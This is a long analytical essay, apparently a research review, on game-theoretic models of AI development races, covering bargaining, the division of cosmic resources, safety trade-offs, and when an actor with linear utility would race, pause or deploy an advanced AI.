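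If A offers 48%, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 52%. If A offers 24%, a weak B accepts and A keeps 76%, but a strong B refuses and A gets an average of 32% from the race that follows. The low offer gives A 54% on average, so a linear A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of a race and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If A had square-root utility, it would make the high offer, which gives it an expected utility of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the low offer. Whether B is weak or strong, both sides prefer some deal to racing, but linear values make A more willing to risk losing that deal for better terms.

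Fearon proves more generally that if A does not know how costly B would find a war, and A's own costs are small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

A cannot solve the problem by asking B whether it has made a breakthrough. A weak B would also say yes, since the claim would double its share, so A has no reason to believe the answer. Fearon's historical example is July 1914. Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect on German leaders.

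B could back up its words with something that a weak B would not dare to do. States mobilise troops for this reason, but such signals often work because they create a real danger of war. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces involved, but it could not correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to fight, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI developer that published its secret method to prove its lead would have the same problem. If two developers' estimates of their own chances of winning also added up to nearly 1.5, they would have to believe the risk of catastrophe was about a third before any split satisfied both.

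Drexler proposes a partial remedy called structured transparency, in which rivals use agreed technical tests to verify what each other's systems can do without revealing how they work. In the example, a test that showed B's true strength would let A offer 48% to a strong B and 24% to a weak one, and there would be no race. A weak B has reason to refuse the test, but if a strong B would take it, A can infer from a refusal that B is weak.

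Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war starts is partly a matter of chance. This is true of the low offer to B, because even someone who knew everything A knows could say only that a race was as likely as not.

### A prize that nobody can divide

Fearon also considers disputes over a prize that cannot be divided, such as the throne of Spain. If only two outcomes are possible, both could lie outside the bargaining range. He finds this argument logically sound but rarely convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

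Galaxies are easy to divide, but control of the first AI system able to settle them may be harder to share. This should be less of a problem for linear actors than for anyone else, because they are risk-neutral and two of them could draw lots for the system without losing expected value. A satiable actor would much prefer a share that was almost certain to satisfy it over an even chance of getting nothing.

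The loser of the draw would have to stand aside, and the winner of any deal would have to keep to it after it no longer needed the other side's consent. This is the commitment problem. Some people also refuse to trade over what they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offers of money can make them less willing to compromise, although they are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another. An actor that saw every galaxy left to its rival as a desecration would have a strongly negative v, which no lottery would change.

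### Who gets the surplus?

The bargaining range leaves open where in it the two sides will settle. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that the side less willing to risk a breakdown gives way. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, define a party's risk limit as the highest chance of disagreement it would accept in order to pursue its own claim instead of taking the other side's offer. When disagreement is worth nothing,

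risk limit = 1 − (utility of the other side's offer) / (utility of one's own claim).

This has the same form as the acceptance threshold, except that the claim replaces the chance of total control. The party with the lower limit makes the next concession.

Suppose A has linear utility and B has square-root utility, and each claims 60% and offers the other 40%. A's risk limit is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or 33%, and B's is 1 − √0.4/√0.6, or 18%, so B concedes even though both made the same claim. But A can still ask for too much. If A claims 75% and B claims 40%, A's limit is 20% and B's is nearly 21%, so A has to concede.

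The concessions lead to the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If A's share is x, that product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x is two thirds. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through the same numbers for the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff. They settle on the midpoint when both have linear utility, but the candidate gets only a third when it has square-root utility. Under a rival rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, the linear side still receives 62%.

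These figures assume that disagreement leaves both sides with nothing. If it leads to a race with even odds and a 20% risk, each side's fallback has a utility of 0.4, and the Nash solution gives the linear actor 64%. A rival with some chance of winning gets a slightly better deal, but the linear actor's share is still larger than its odds of winning.

### The advantage of posing as linear

If linear actors get better deals, every actor has a reason to appear linear. Kıbrıs turns the tariff example into a game in which each side declares its utility and the Nash solution divides the prize. The shares for an actor bargaining over the cosmos would be as follows.

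| | Rival declares linear utility | Rival declares square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Actor declares linear utility | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Actor declares square-root utility | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each actor does better by declaring linear utility, whatever its rival does. Both therefore declare it regardless of their real preferences, and each gets half. The actor whose utility really is linear loses out, because it would have received two thirds if both had been honest.

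The result above holds only if neither party may go beyond linear and claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003) drops that restriction in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* and finds no single best lie. Many different divisions can result, and a party that commits itself first can pick the one it likes. If both claim too much, they cannot agree, and in Gómez's game a coin toss then gives everything to one of them. In an AI race, they would also risk a catastrophe.

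Pretending to be linear can destroy a deal even without such extreme claims. Suppose A is linear, B has square-root utility, and each believes that a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that it has a 70% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. A needs 56% of the resources to accept a deal and B needs only 31%, so they have 13% to spare despite their optimism. If B insists that it is linear, it has to demand 56% too, and no split appears to satisfy both. B must then back down or join a race that it never preferred. An actor's statement that only total control will satisfy it is therefore poor evidence that it has linear values. The deals it accepts when it has nobody to impress would be better evidence.

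### Does abundance make sharing attractive?

Drexler bases his case for cooperation on expected abundance as well as the uncertainty of the race. He thinks it is easier to predict what advanced AI will eventually make possible than who will get there first, and he expects a huge increase in what people can produce. Rivals could then pursue goals that benefit them all without any of them sacrificing its core interests. He calls such goals "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because a Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If everyone can have far more than they have now, fighting over the division looks foolish.

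Satiable actors would agree on a split. At even odds and a 20% risk, a satiable actor with the curve from the earlier tables would accept 1% of the cosmos rather than race. Only one side needs to be satiable. A linear actor demands 40%, which leaves 59% of the cosmos to divide between them, and the Nash solution (with disagreement worth nothing) gives the satiable actor about 8% and the linear one 92%. Both then get nearly everything they want. Tomasik compares this with insurance, where a large insurer is roughly neutral about the risk of losing a few million dollars, its customers are not, and both gain from the contract.

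The argument fails for two linear actors. Let R be the total amount of resources. A share is worth sR to a linear actor, and racing is worth (1 − c)pR, so R cancels out when the actor compares them. At even odds and a 20% risk, the actor demands at least 40% whether there are 20 billion galaxies or 200 billion. A tenth of a richer universe is worth more, but the actor also gives up proportionally more by accepting it.

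Drexler is still correct that even a contest over resources need not be zero-sum, since two linear actors can avoid losing c by agreeing. But c depends on how dangerous the race is, so his warnings about danger should influence them more than his account of abundance. He argues, for example, that a state that believed it was losing the race might turn to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. If that danger raised c from 20% to 40%, the smallest share each side would accept at even odds would fall from 40% to 30%, and the bargaining range would double.

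Abundance might even make a deal harder if great wealth turns satiable people into linear ones. Forethought notes that many people could get most of what they want with few resources if they bargained over the future today, before becoming rich.

Whether this ruins a deal depends on what the rich stand to lose. Take the person from earlier whose values are nine tenths satiable and one tenth linear, and suppose that only a catastrophe could now threaten their satiable wants. A race with even odds and no risk of catastrophe would be worth 0.95 to them, so they would demand half of the cosmos to stay out of it. But signing a deal is worth at least 0.90 to them even if they get no more galaxies, and a race with just over a 5% risk of catastrophe is worth less than that.

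## What do models of AI races predict for such actors?

Two linear actors can both gain by splitting the cosmos, but only if someone offers a split. If the rival will race whatever happens, the actor must either race too or let the rival race alone. Few mathematical models of such races consider how the racers value resources, but nearly all include how bad losing is compared with winning and with catastrophe. Linear values affect the results through that comparison.

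### When nobody offers a share

An actor that stays out of the race gets v, the value it places on the rival's victory, unless the rival causes a catastrophe. If v is 0, staying out is worth nothing and racing is worth (1 − c)p, where c is the chance of catastrophe and p is the actor's chance of winning. Racing is therefore the better choice whenever the actor has any chance of winning and catastrophe is not certain.

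Suppose a rival racing alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a latecomer joins, the competition raises that risk to 90%, and the latecomer has only a 5% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Joining therefore gives the latecomer an expected 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the cosmos, or 100 million galaxies. A linear actor with v = 0 would join for this gain, even though doing so cuts everyone's chance of survival from 90% to 10%.

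A little common ground makes a big difference here. If r is the risk when the rival races alone, staying out is worth (1 − r)v, and the actor's threshold becomes

c* = 1 − (1 − r)v / [p + (1 − p)v].

If the latecomer thinks the cosmos would be half as valuable under its rival's control as under its own, v is 0.5 and the threshold is about 14%. The risk is 10% if it stays out, so it would join only if joining added less than about 4 percentage points. If joining added no risk, it would join at any v below 1.

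### How much safety a racer gives up

An actor that would accept any risk still prefers a lower one, because it would lose the prize in a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety racers give up to get ahead. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

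μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

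Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with a probability of 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth e times the safety level, because the AI works only with that probability. The team therefore gains

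ε × e × safety / μ.

But the team might have won anyway, with a probability of 1/n, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own choice, when the gain equals the loss. That gives

safety = μ/(en)

disaster risk = 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

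When μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% risk of disaster. Lowering the enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk. Five teams with an enmity of 1 face an 80% risk, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Since 1 − e is the value of a rival's success, e is 1 − v. Linear actors with different goals usually have a v close to 0, so their enmity should be close to 1. This is an inference, as Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss how teams value resources. They treat enmity as closer to hostility, but two linear actors could like each other and still have an enmity of 1 if neither values what the other would do with the galaxies.

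The shape of an actor's utility curve can matter as much as its feelings about its rival. Suppose everyone expects the winner to leave the loser a tenth of the cosmos, and no one cares what happens to the rest. A linear actor values that share at 0.10, so its enmity is 0.9, and two such actors run a 44% risk. The satiable actor from the earlier tables values it at 0.993, so its enmity is below 0.01, and two such actors run no risk.

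Two linear actors with an enmity of 1 each have a 25% chance of total control, because each wins half the time and the winner's AI works half the time. If both took every precaution, each would have a 50% chance. But either could then gain by taking slightly less care, so they would need some way to enforce an agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. Trust alone would reduce enmity less among linear actors, because an actor can trust its rival completely and still dislike its plans. Merging teams would help by reducing their number. A believable promise by the winner to share the prize would also help. The model does not cover enmities above 1, so it leaves out actors that would rather die than see a rival win.

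### What rivals know about each other

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', less capable teams take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two linear teams, that is half their capability. The most capable team always wins, but if its capability is low, it will have taken few precautions.

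If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake it, the second team would need a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. When enmity is 1, the second team gets nothing by losing, so it would overtake whenever doing so left its AI any chance of working. The leader can prevent that only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, the second team is more willing to lose, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity.

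The formulas give the following average disaster risks when μ is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

If capability matters twice as much (μ = 2), two teams with an enmity of 1 run no risk when they know nothing about capabilities, a 33% risk when each knows only its own, and a 42% risk when both are public. Linear actors therefore seem to have good reason to fear openness. This conflicts with Drexler's proposal for structured transparency, which helped two rivals agree on a split by showing how strong each was. If no split is on offer, rivals might only learn from the same tests that they are close enough for racing harder to be worthwhile.

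In this model the best score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The higher the race's decisiveness, m, the less luck matters. When m is 2, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55% of the time. When m is 10, it wins 73% of the time. In the limit, as m grows, the leader always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

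Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. Consider two linear rivals with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's. The formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a disaster risk of 50% if the better performer always wins. As luck matters more, the risk falls to 42% at an m of 10, 31% at 5, and zero at 2. Even actors that would accept any risk rather than lose may therefore take every precaution if recklessness hardly improves their odds of winning.

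Luck also weakens the case against openness. Rivals that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when m rises above about 6.

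Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. That is plausible, although the Soviet leaders had a reason not to disclose anything because they were bluffing.

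The model also predicts that states take more care when they consider a disaster worse, but that a careful state takes less care if its rival is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues have democracies and autocracies in mind, but the same logic applies if one racer has linear values and sees a disaster as no worse than losing. An opponent that dreads extinction might still give up some safety to keep pace.

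### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

One might expect racers to become more careful as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they do not, provided the catastrophe hits everyone equally. Tan models two risk-neutral states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, at any moment. The first to deploy pays a cost, I, and wins a prize, G, if the AI is safe. In the harshest version, the other state gets nothing. With probability c, the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The two positions are therefore worth

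leader: (1 − c)G − cD − I

follower: −cD.

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − c)G − I, because D cancels out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The follower bears the catastrophe too, so its size gives neither state a reason to let the other lead.

Suppose the prize is 20, deployment costs 8, the risk is 20%, and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. Leading is then worth −12 and following −20. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, which is worth 0, but each would deploy to stop the other from doing so first. If a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, leading is worth −192 and following −200, so leading is still better by 8.

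States prefer leading to following once the prize is larger than I/(1 − c), which is 10 in this example. But they prefer deploying to nobody deploying only if the prize is larger than (I + cD)/(1 − c), which is 35 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states rush to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. A worse catastrophe, meaning a larger D, widens this region because it raises only the upper limit. When D is 1,000, the region extends from 10 to 260.

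The harm from the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because a state whose AI fails wins no prize. If the risk rises from 20% to 60%, neither state wants to lead unless the prize is at least 20. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would not by itself stop the race. This follows if people learn only how terrible a larger disaster would be. If they also learn that a larger disaster is more likely than they thought, the model implies that some races would stop.

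A linear actor with v at 0 considers losing to a safe rival as bad as extinction, so it does not need to be trapped into racing. It can enter the suicide region only if it would have something of value as long as nobody deployed. If that would be half of the cosmos, and we ignore the cost of deployment, the actor wants to deploy at any risk up to 50%, because leading is worth 1 − c. Above 50%, it would prefer that neither side deployed, but it will still go first if it expects its rival to deploy at any moment, since following is worth nothing.

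### Does waiting lower the risk?

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that, if the state waited, the rival would deploy at the same moment with an equally safe AI. But safety improves with research time in Tan's model, so a rival that deployed later would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. The state's expected loss from catastrophe then falls from 0.20D to 0.15D if it waits, and the advantage of leading shrinks from 8 to 8 − 0.05D. That advantage is 3 when D is 100, and the state prefers to wait when D is above 160.

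Tan also considers a state that thinks its rival is less careful. If the rival's AI would carry a risk of 25%, the advantage of leading grows to 8 + 0.05D. Tan calls the added term the "saviour premium", since the state races partly to save the world from its rival. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out only when the two risks are equal. A larger D slows the race if waiting makes the world safer, but speeds it up if waiting leaves the world to someone more reckless.

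None of this changes the decision of a linear actor with v = 0. A safer rival is no better for this actor than a dangerous one, because the actor gets nothing in either case. Tan's conclusion that the size of the catastrophe does not matter is therefore more secure for this actor than for the states in the model. The actor would wait only if waiting left it a good enough chance of winning later.

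Waiting may also affect whether the rival keeps developing AI. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop AI until each decides to stop for good. More development increases a firm's profits but could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping removes the risk of future disaster. If its rival stood still, a firm would continue as long as the next step raised its later profits by a larger percentage than the risk it added. For example, it would accept a 2% risk for 3% more profit, but not a 4% risk.

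If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither races past the stopping point this rule sets, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, a firm that stops may leave its rival racing for a long time, and fear of this can keep both racing until disaster. When the firms also strongly doubt each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Learning of decisions faster does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

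A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets the firms pause and restart while safety research catches up. Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and that safety research advances at half the speed of racing. Firms that pace themselves to match safety research then give up half of that growth, so both would be better off pacing once racing carried an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. They may race anyway, because racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risks, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risks only pacing is.

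Hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the earlier results on information, because knowing how capable a rival is can make a close race more dangerous, while promptly seeing that it has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too. Two linear actors might therefore want inspectors who could confirm a pause without revealing who was ahead.

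They would still be harder to stop than these firms. The firms earn profits throughout and would lose them in a disaster, whereas an actor that cares only about total control has almost nothing until it wins. If one more month of development would double its chance of winning, the percentage rule implies that it would continue at much higher risks than a firm would accept. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the danger to others, and the contest for the prize. A linear actor may be perfectly patient, but if v is 0, it ignores its rival's losses and gains as much as possible from winning the contest.

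### When restraint is stable

Other models let the rival choose whether to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. It assumes that one or the other will build AGI. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance is higher, say 75%. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss.

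In this example, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 25 percentage points, so it gains 0.25(A − B). If the shared cost is smaller than this, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If the shared cost is larger, they are in a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

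Mutual acceleration remains stable because, here too, a country whose rival accelerates will bear the shared loss whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate to improve its odds. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues about how to treat a rival that is certain to race, but disagrees about whether to assume that the rival will. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race, when the countries can still choose to cooperate, while in the AGI race the rival's acceleration is already the default. That may be true of some rivals, but the model cannot establish it, and a state that assumes it without checking could start a race that nobody wanted.

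In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a linear actor can be represented by assigning a value of 1 to winning and 0 to losing or catastrophe. Mutual restraint gives the actor an even chance of total control, which it values as much as a guaranteed half. Accelerating alone gives it a 75% chance if no catastrophe happens. It therefore prefers accelerating alone to mutual restraint only if the risk of catastrophe is below its acceptance threshold of 1 − 0.5/0.75, or 33%. Above that threshold, two linear actors can sustain mutual restraint, although each would still accelerate at any risk if it expected the other to.

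In a longer version of the model, the countries also receive payoffs in every round before AGI arrives. If careful development yields more in those rounds, this can support restraint, but it would hardly influence an actor that wants the whole cosmos. Suppose careful development yields one unit more per round than accelerating alone, and accelerating yields a net gain of a billion units when AGI arrives. Countries that commit to one strategy in advance would then hold back only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round were below about one in a billion.

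In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state that pauses makes its AI completely safe, while one that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. One state still wins if both pause, so a pause is more like a slow, careful race than a permanent ban. If two equally capable states face little technological uncertainty, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

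If a state values a safe victory at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −C, it will pause alongside its rival once C is about 1.6 or more. In other words, the gap between losing and catastrophe must be at least about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. If C is above about 8.9, the state will pause even if its rival races. This second result can't occur in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where one country's acceleration brings the full shared cost. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against a racer still wins 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe, so pausing lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. A state that dreads catastrophe enough will accept worse odds of winning for that reduction.

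A linear actor does not have this dread, so its C is close to 0. The table shows what each combination of choices is then worth to it, with the same odds but different values for the rival's victory.

| Value of the rival's victory | Both pause | Races while rival pauses | Pauses while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
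| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

When v is 0 or 0.5, the actor races whatever its rival does. Two such actors end up racing each other, although each would do better if both paused. When v is above about 0.61, the actor is willing to pause if its rival does. At about 0.9, if the rival races, the actor does equally well by pausing or racing. A large amount of common ground can therefore replace the fear of catastrophe as a reason for restraint.

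Luck could replace it too. If the outcome were uncertain enough that racing alone raised a state's chance of winning only from 50% to 58%, even a linear actor with v at 0 would pause alongside its rival, since the gain would no longer justify a 15% risk. A state that is far ahead also has less to gain from racing. (The figures above are for equally capable states, where the temptation to race is shared.)

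### How good winning is, compared with peace

The models differ most in what they assume racers gain by winning and lose in a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, measures both against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. It argues that the race becomes a coordination game once the risk of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is what a winner gains and D is what everyone loses in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% is enough. The post calls a factor of nine conservative because a catastrophe would probably mean extinction.

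A commenter objects that an actor could gain more by winning than it would lose from doom, because the winner can use all reachable resources for its own values. This describes a linear actor. If it expects a tenth of the cosmos in a world without superintelligence, it gains 0.9 by winning and loses 0.1 from doom. This reverses the factor of nine, and the race becomes a coordination game only when the risk exceeds 90%. The commenter considers this irrelevant in practice because real decision-makers do not use utilitarian mathematics. That is a reason to doubt that leaders have linear values, but the problem remains if one of them does.

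Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the effect of linear values explicit in *Part III* of a series on computer chips that can verify or enforce AI agreements. They ask when a state would secretly break an agreement and start a race. They estimate that a state with linear values would consider winning 2 to 10 times as good as the agreement, depending on its share. This ratio is 1/s, and their condition for a stable agreement is equivalent to the earlier threshold, that the risk must be above 1 − s/p.

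For their main calculation, Aarne and Petrie assume that states are between linear and satiable, so that winning is at most 1.5 times as good as the agreement. If a race would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would break the agreement only if doing so gave it at least a 74% chance of winning. They think chips that quickly reveal cheating could keep a cheater's chance below that. But a linear state that gets half of the cosmos under the agreement would need only a 56% chance, and one that gets a tenth would need only 11%. Quick detection might keep a cheater's chance near 50%, but it could hardly push it below 11%. An agreement with a linear state therefore depends far more on giving it a large share.

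More evidence of danger could also help, but only if it convinced a linear actor that extinction was more likely than the actor had thought. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a race model to include existential risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because experts, governments and the public now think losing control of AI would be worse than they used to think. But a linear actor could agree with all of them about how terrible extinction would be and still race.

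## When would a linear actor deploy an advanced AI alone?

Now suppose that one developer is so far ahead that it is sure to win total control if it deploys its AI and the AI is safe. Everyone else offers it a share of the cosmos to hold back, and it trusts the offer. Its winning chance, p, is 1, so the earlier rule for racing simplifies, and it deploys when

1 − c > s.

A guaranteed 40% share therefore deters the actor only if the risk of catastrophe is above 60%, compared with 20% when the actor had even odds of winning.

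The leader's decision still depends on how much it values what others would do with their share. If it values resources controlled by others half as much as its own, a deal that gives it 40% of the cosmos is worth 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70 of total control, and it deploys alone only if the risk of catastrophe is below 30%.

This assumes that the leader must deploy now or never. It could instead keep working on safety and deploy later, and linear values can make waiting very attractive.

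### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star powered a computer that performed 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, those computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. About 10³⁸ potential lives would then be lost with every century of delay, or 10²⁹ a second.

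Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only about a billionth of their value. By his estimate, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. For a leader that expects to win 20 billion galaxies, waiting a year is equivalent to losing 20 of them, and adding one percentage point of risk is equivalent to losing 200 million.

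Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians is "Minimize existential risk!" A linear leader with v at 0 has to modify it, because being overtaken by a careful rival is as bad for the leader as extinction. Suppose waiting would cut the catastrophe risk from 20% to 5%, and let o be the chance that a rival overtakes the leader in the meantime. Waiting is worth 0.95(1 − o) and deploying now is worth 0.80, so the leader waits if

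o < 1 − 0.80/0.95,

which is about 16%. Common ground makes it more patient. If v were 0.5 and the rival's AI carried a 20% risk, being overtaken would be worth 0.40 instead of nothing, and the leader would wait as long as o was below 27%.

The option to wait also makes the leader less willing to settle for a smaller share of the cosmos. If nobody can overtake it, it expects 95% from waiting and then deploying, so it would refuse any offer of less. People who can't offer that much could still make the leader more careful by not trying to overtake it.

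### How long would it wait?

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) looks for the deployment date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. In the model, AI gets safer each year, but something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, might destroy humanity first. The best date is when waiting slightly longer would raise the chance of a safe deployment by the same percentage as it would lower the chance of surviving until deployment.

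The same rule applies to a linear leader if we replace the background risk of extinction with h, the annual chance that the leader loses its opportunity for any reason, including a rival's victory. If the catastrophe risk falls at a yearly rate a, the leader should deploy once that risk has dropped to h/(a + h). The table assumes that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes a about 0.105.

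| Annual chance of losing the opportunity | Risk at which the leader deploys | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 2% | 16% | 2 years |
| 5% | 20% | none |

The leader's patience depends heavily on how secure its lead is, and also on valuing the future as much as the present. A leader that discounted the future by 3% a year would act as if it faced an extra 3% annual chance of losing its opportunity, and would deploy at once even without rivals.

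Binder points out that actors who care mainly about their own survival face a higher h than humanity does, so they will take more risk than is best for everyone. Sharing a safety technique might therefore backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, a leader with an h of 1% would deploy immediately, although humanity might do better to wait until the risk was below 1%.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing considers the question from the viewpoint of people now alive. His life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it imply annual death rates, m₀ and m₁, of 2.5% and 0.07%. People who want to maximise their expected remaining years should launch when the risk has fallen to

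(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + a).

Under the table's assumptions, that is 18.6%, so they should wait about eight months. Someone with only ten years left should launch immediately at any risk up to 48%.

A linear leader with a secure lead can therefore be far more patient than a mortal, self-interested one, but only if its goals outlive it, as those of an institution, an AI or an altruist might. A person who wants to own galaxies and enjoy them personally may have linear values, but would hurry almost as much as anyone else.

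Bostrom also expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study the system itself. He recommends reaching that point quickly and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years. The front-runner could pause for as long as its lead lasts, which requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A linear leader with v at 0 would like this plan but end the pause earlier, since it loses everything if a competitor passes it. Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months long, which would leave such a leader little time to pause.

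### When the danger continues

So far, the leader takes the risk once. Jones's model with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction shows what happens when the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. Let L be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

annual risk × L ≤ annual growth.

Jones puts L at about 6 for the average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. The AI is worth using at first, because 1% of 6 is less than 10%. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so L rises, and they should stop using the AI when L reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how curved their utility function is.

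For a linear actor, L is always 1. It keeps going whenever growth is faster than the annual risk.

| Utility | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no limit | no limit | approaches 100% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

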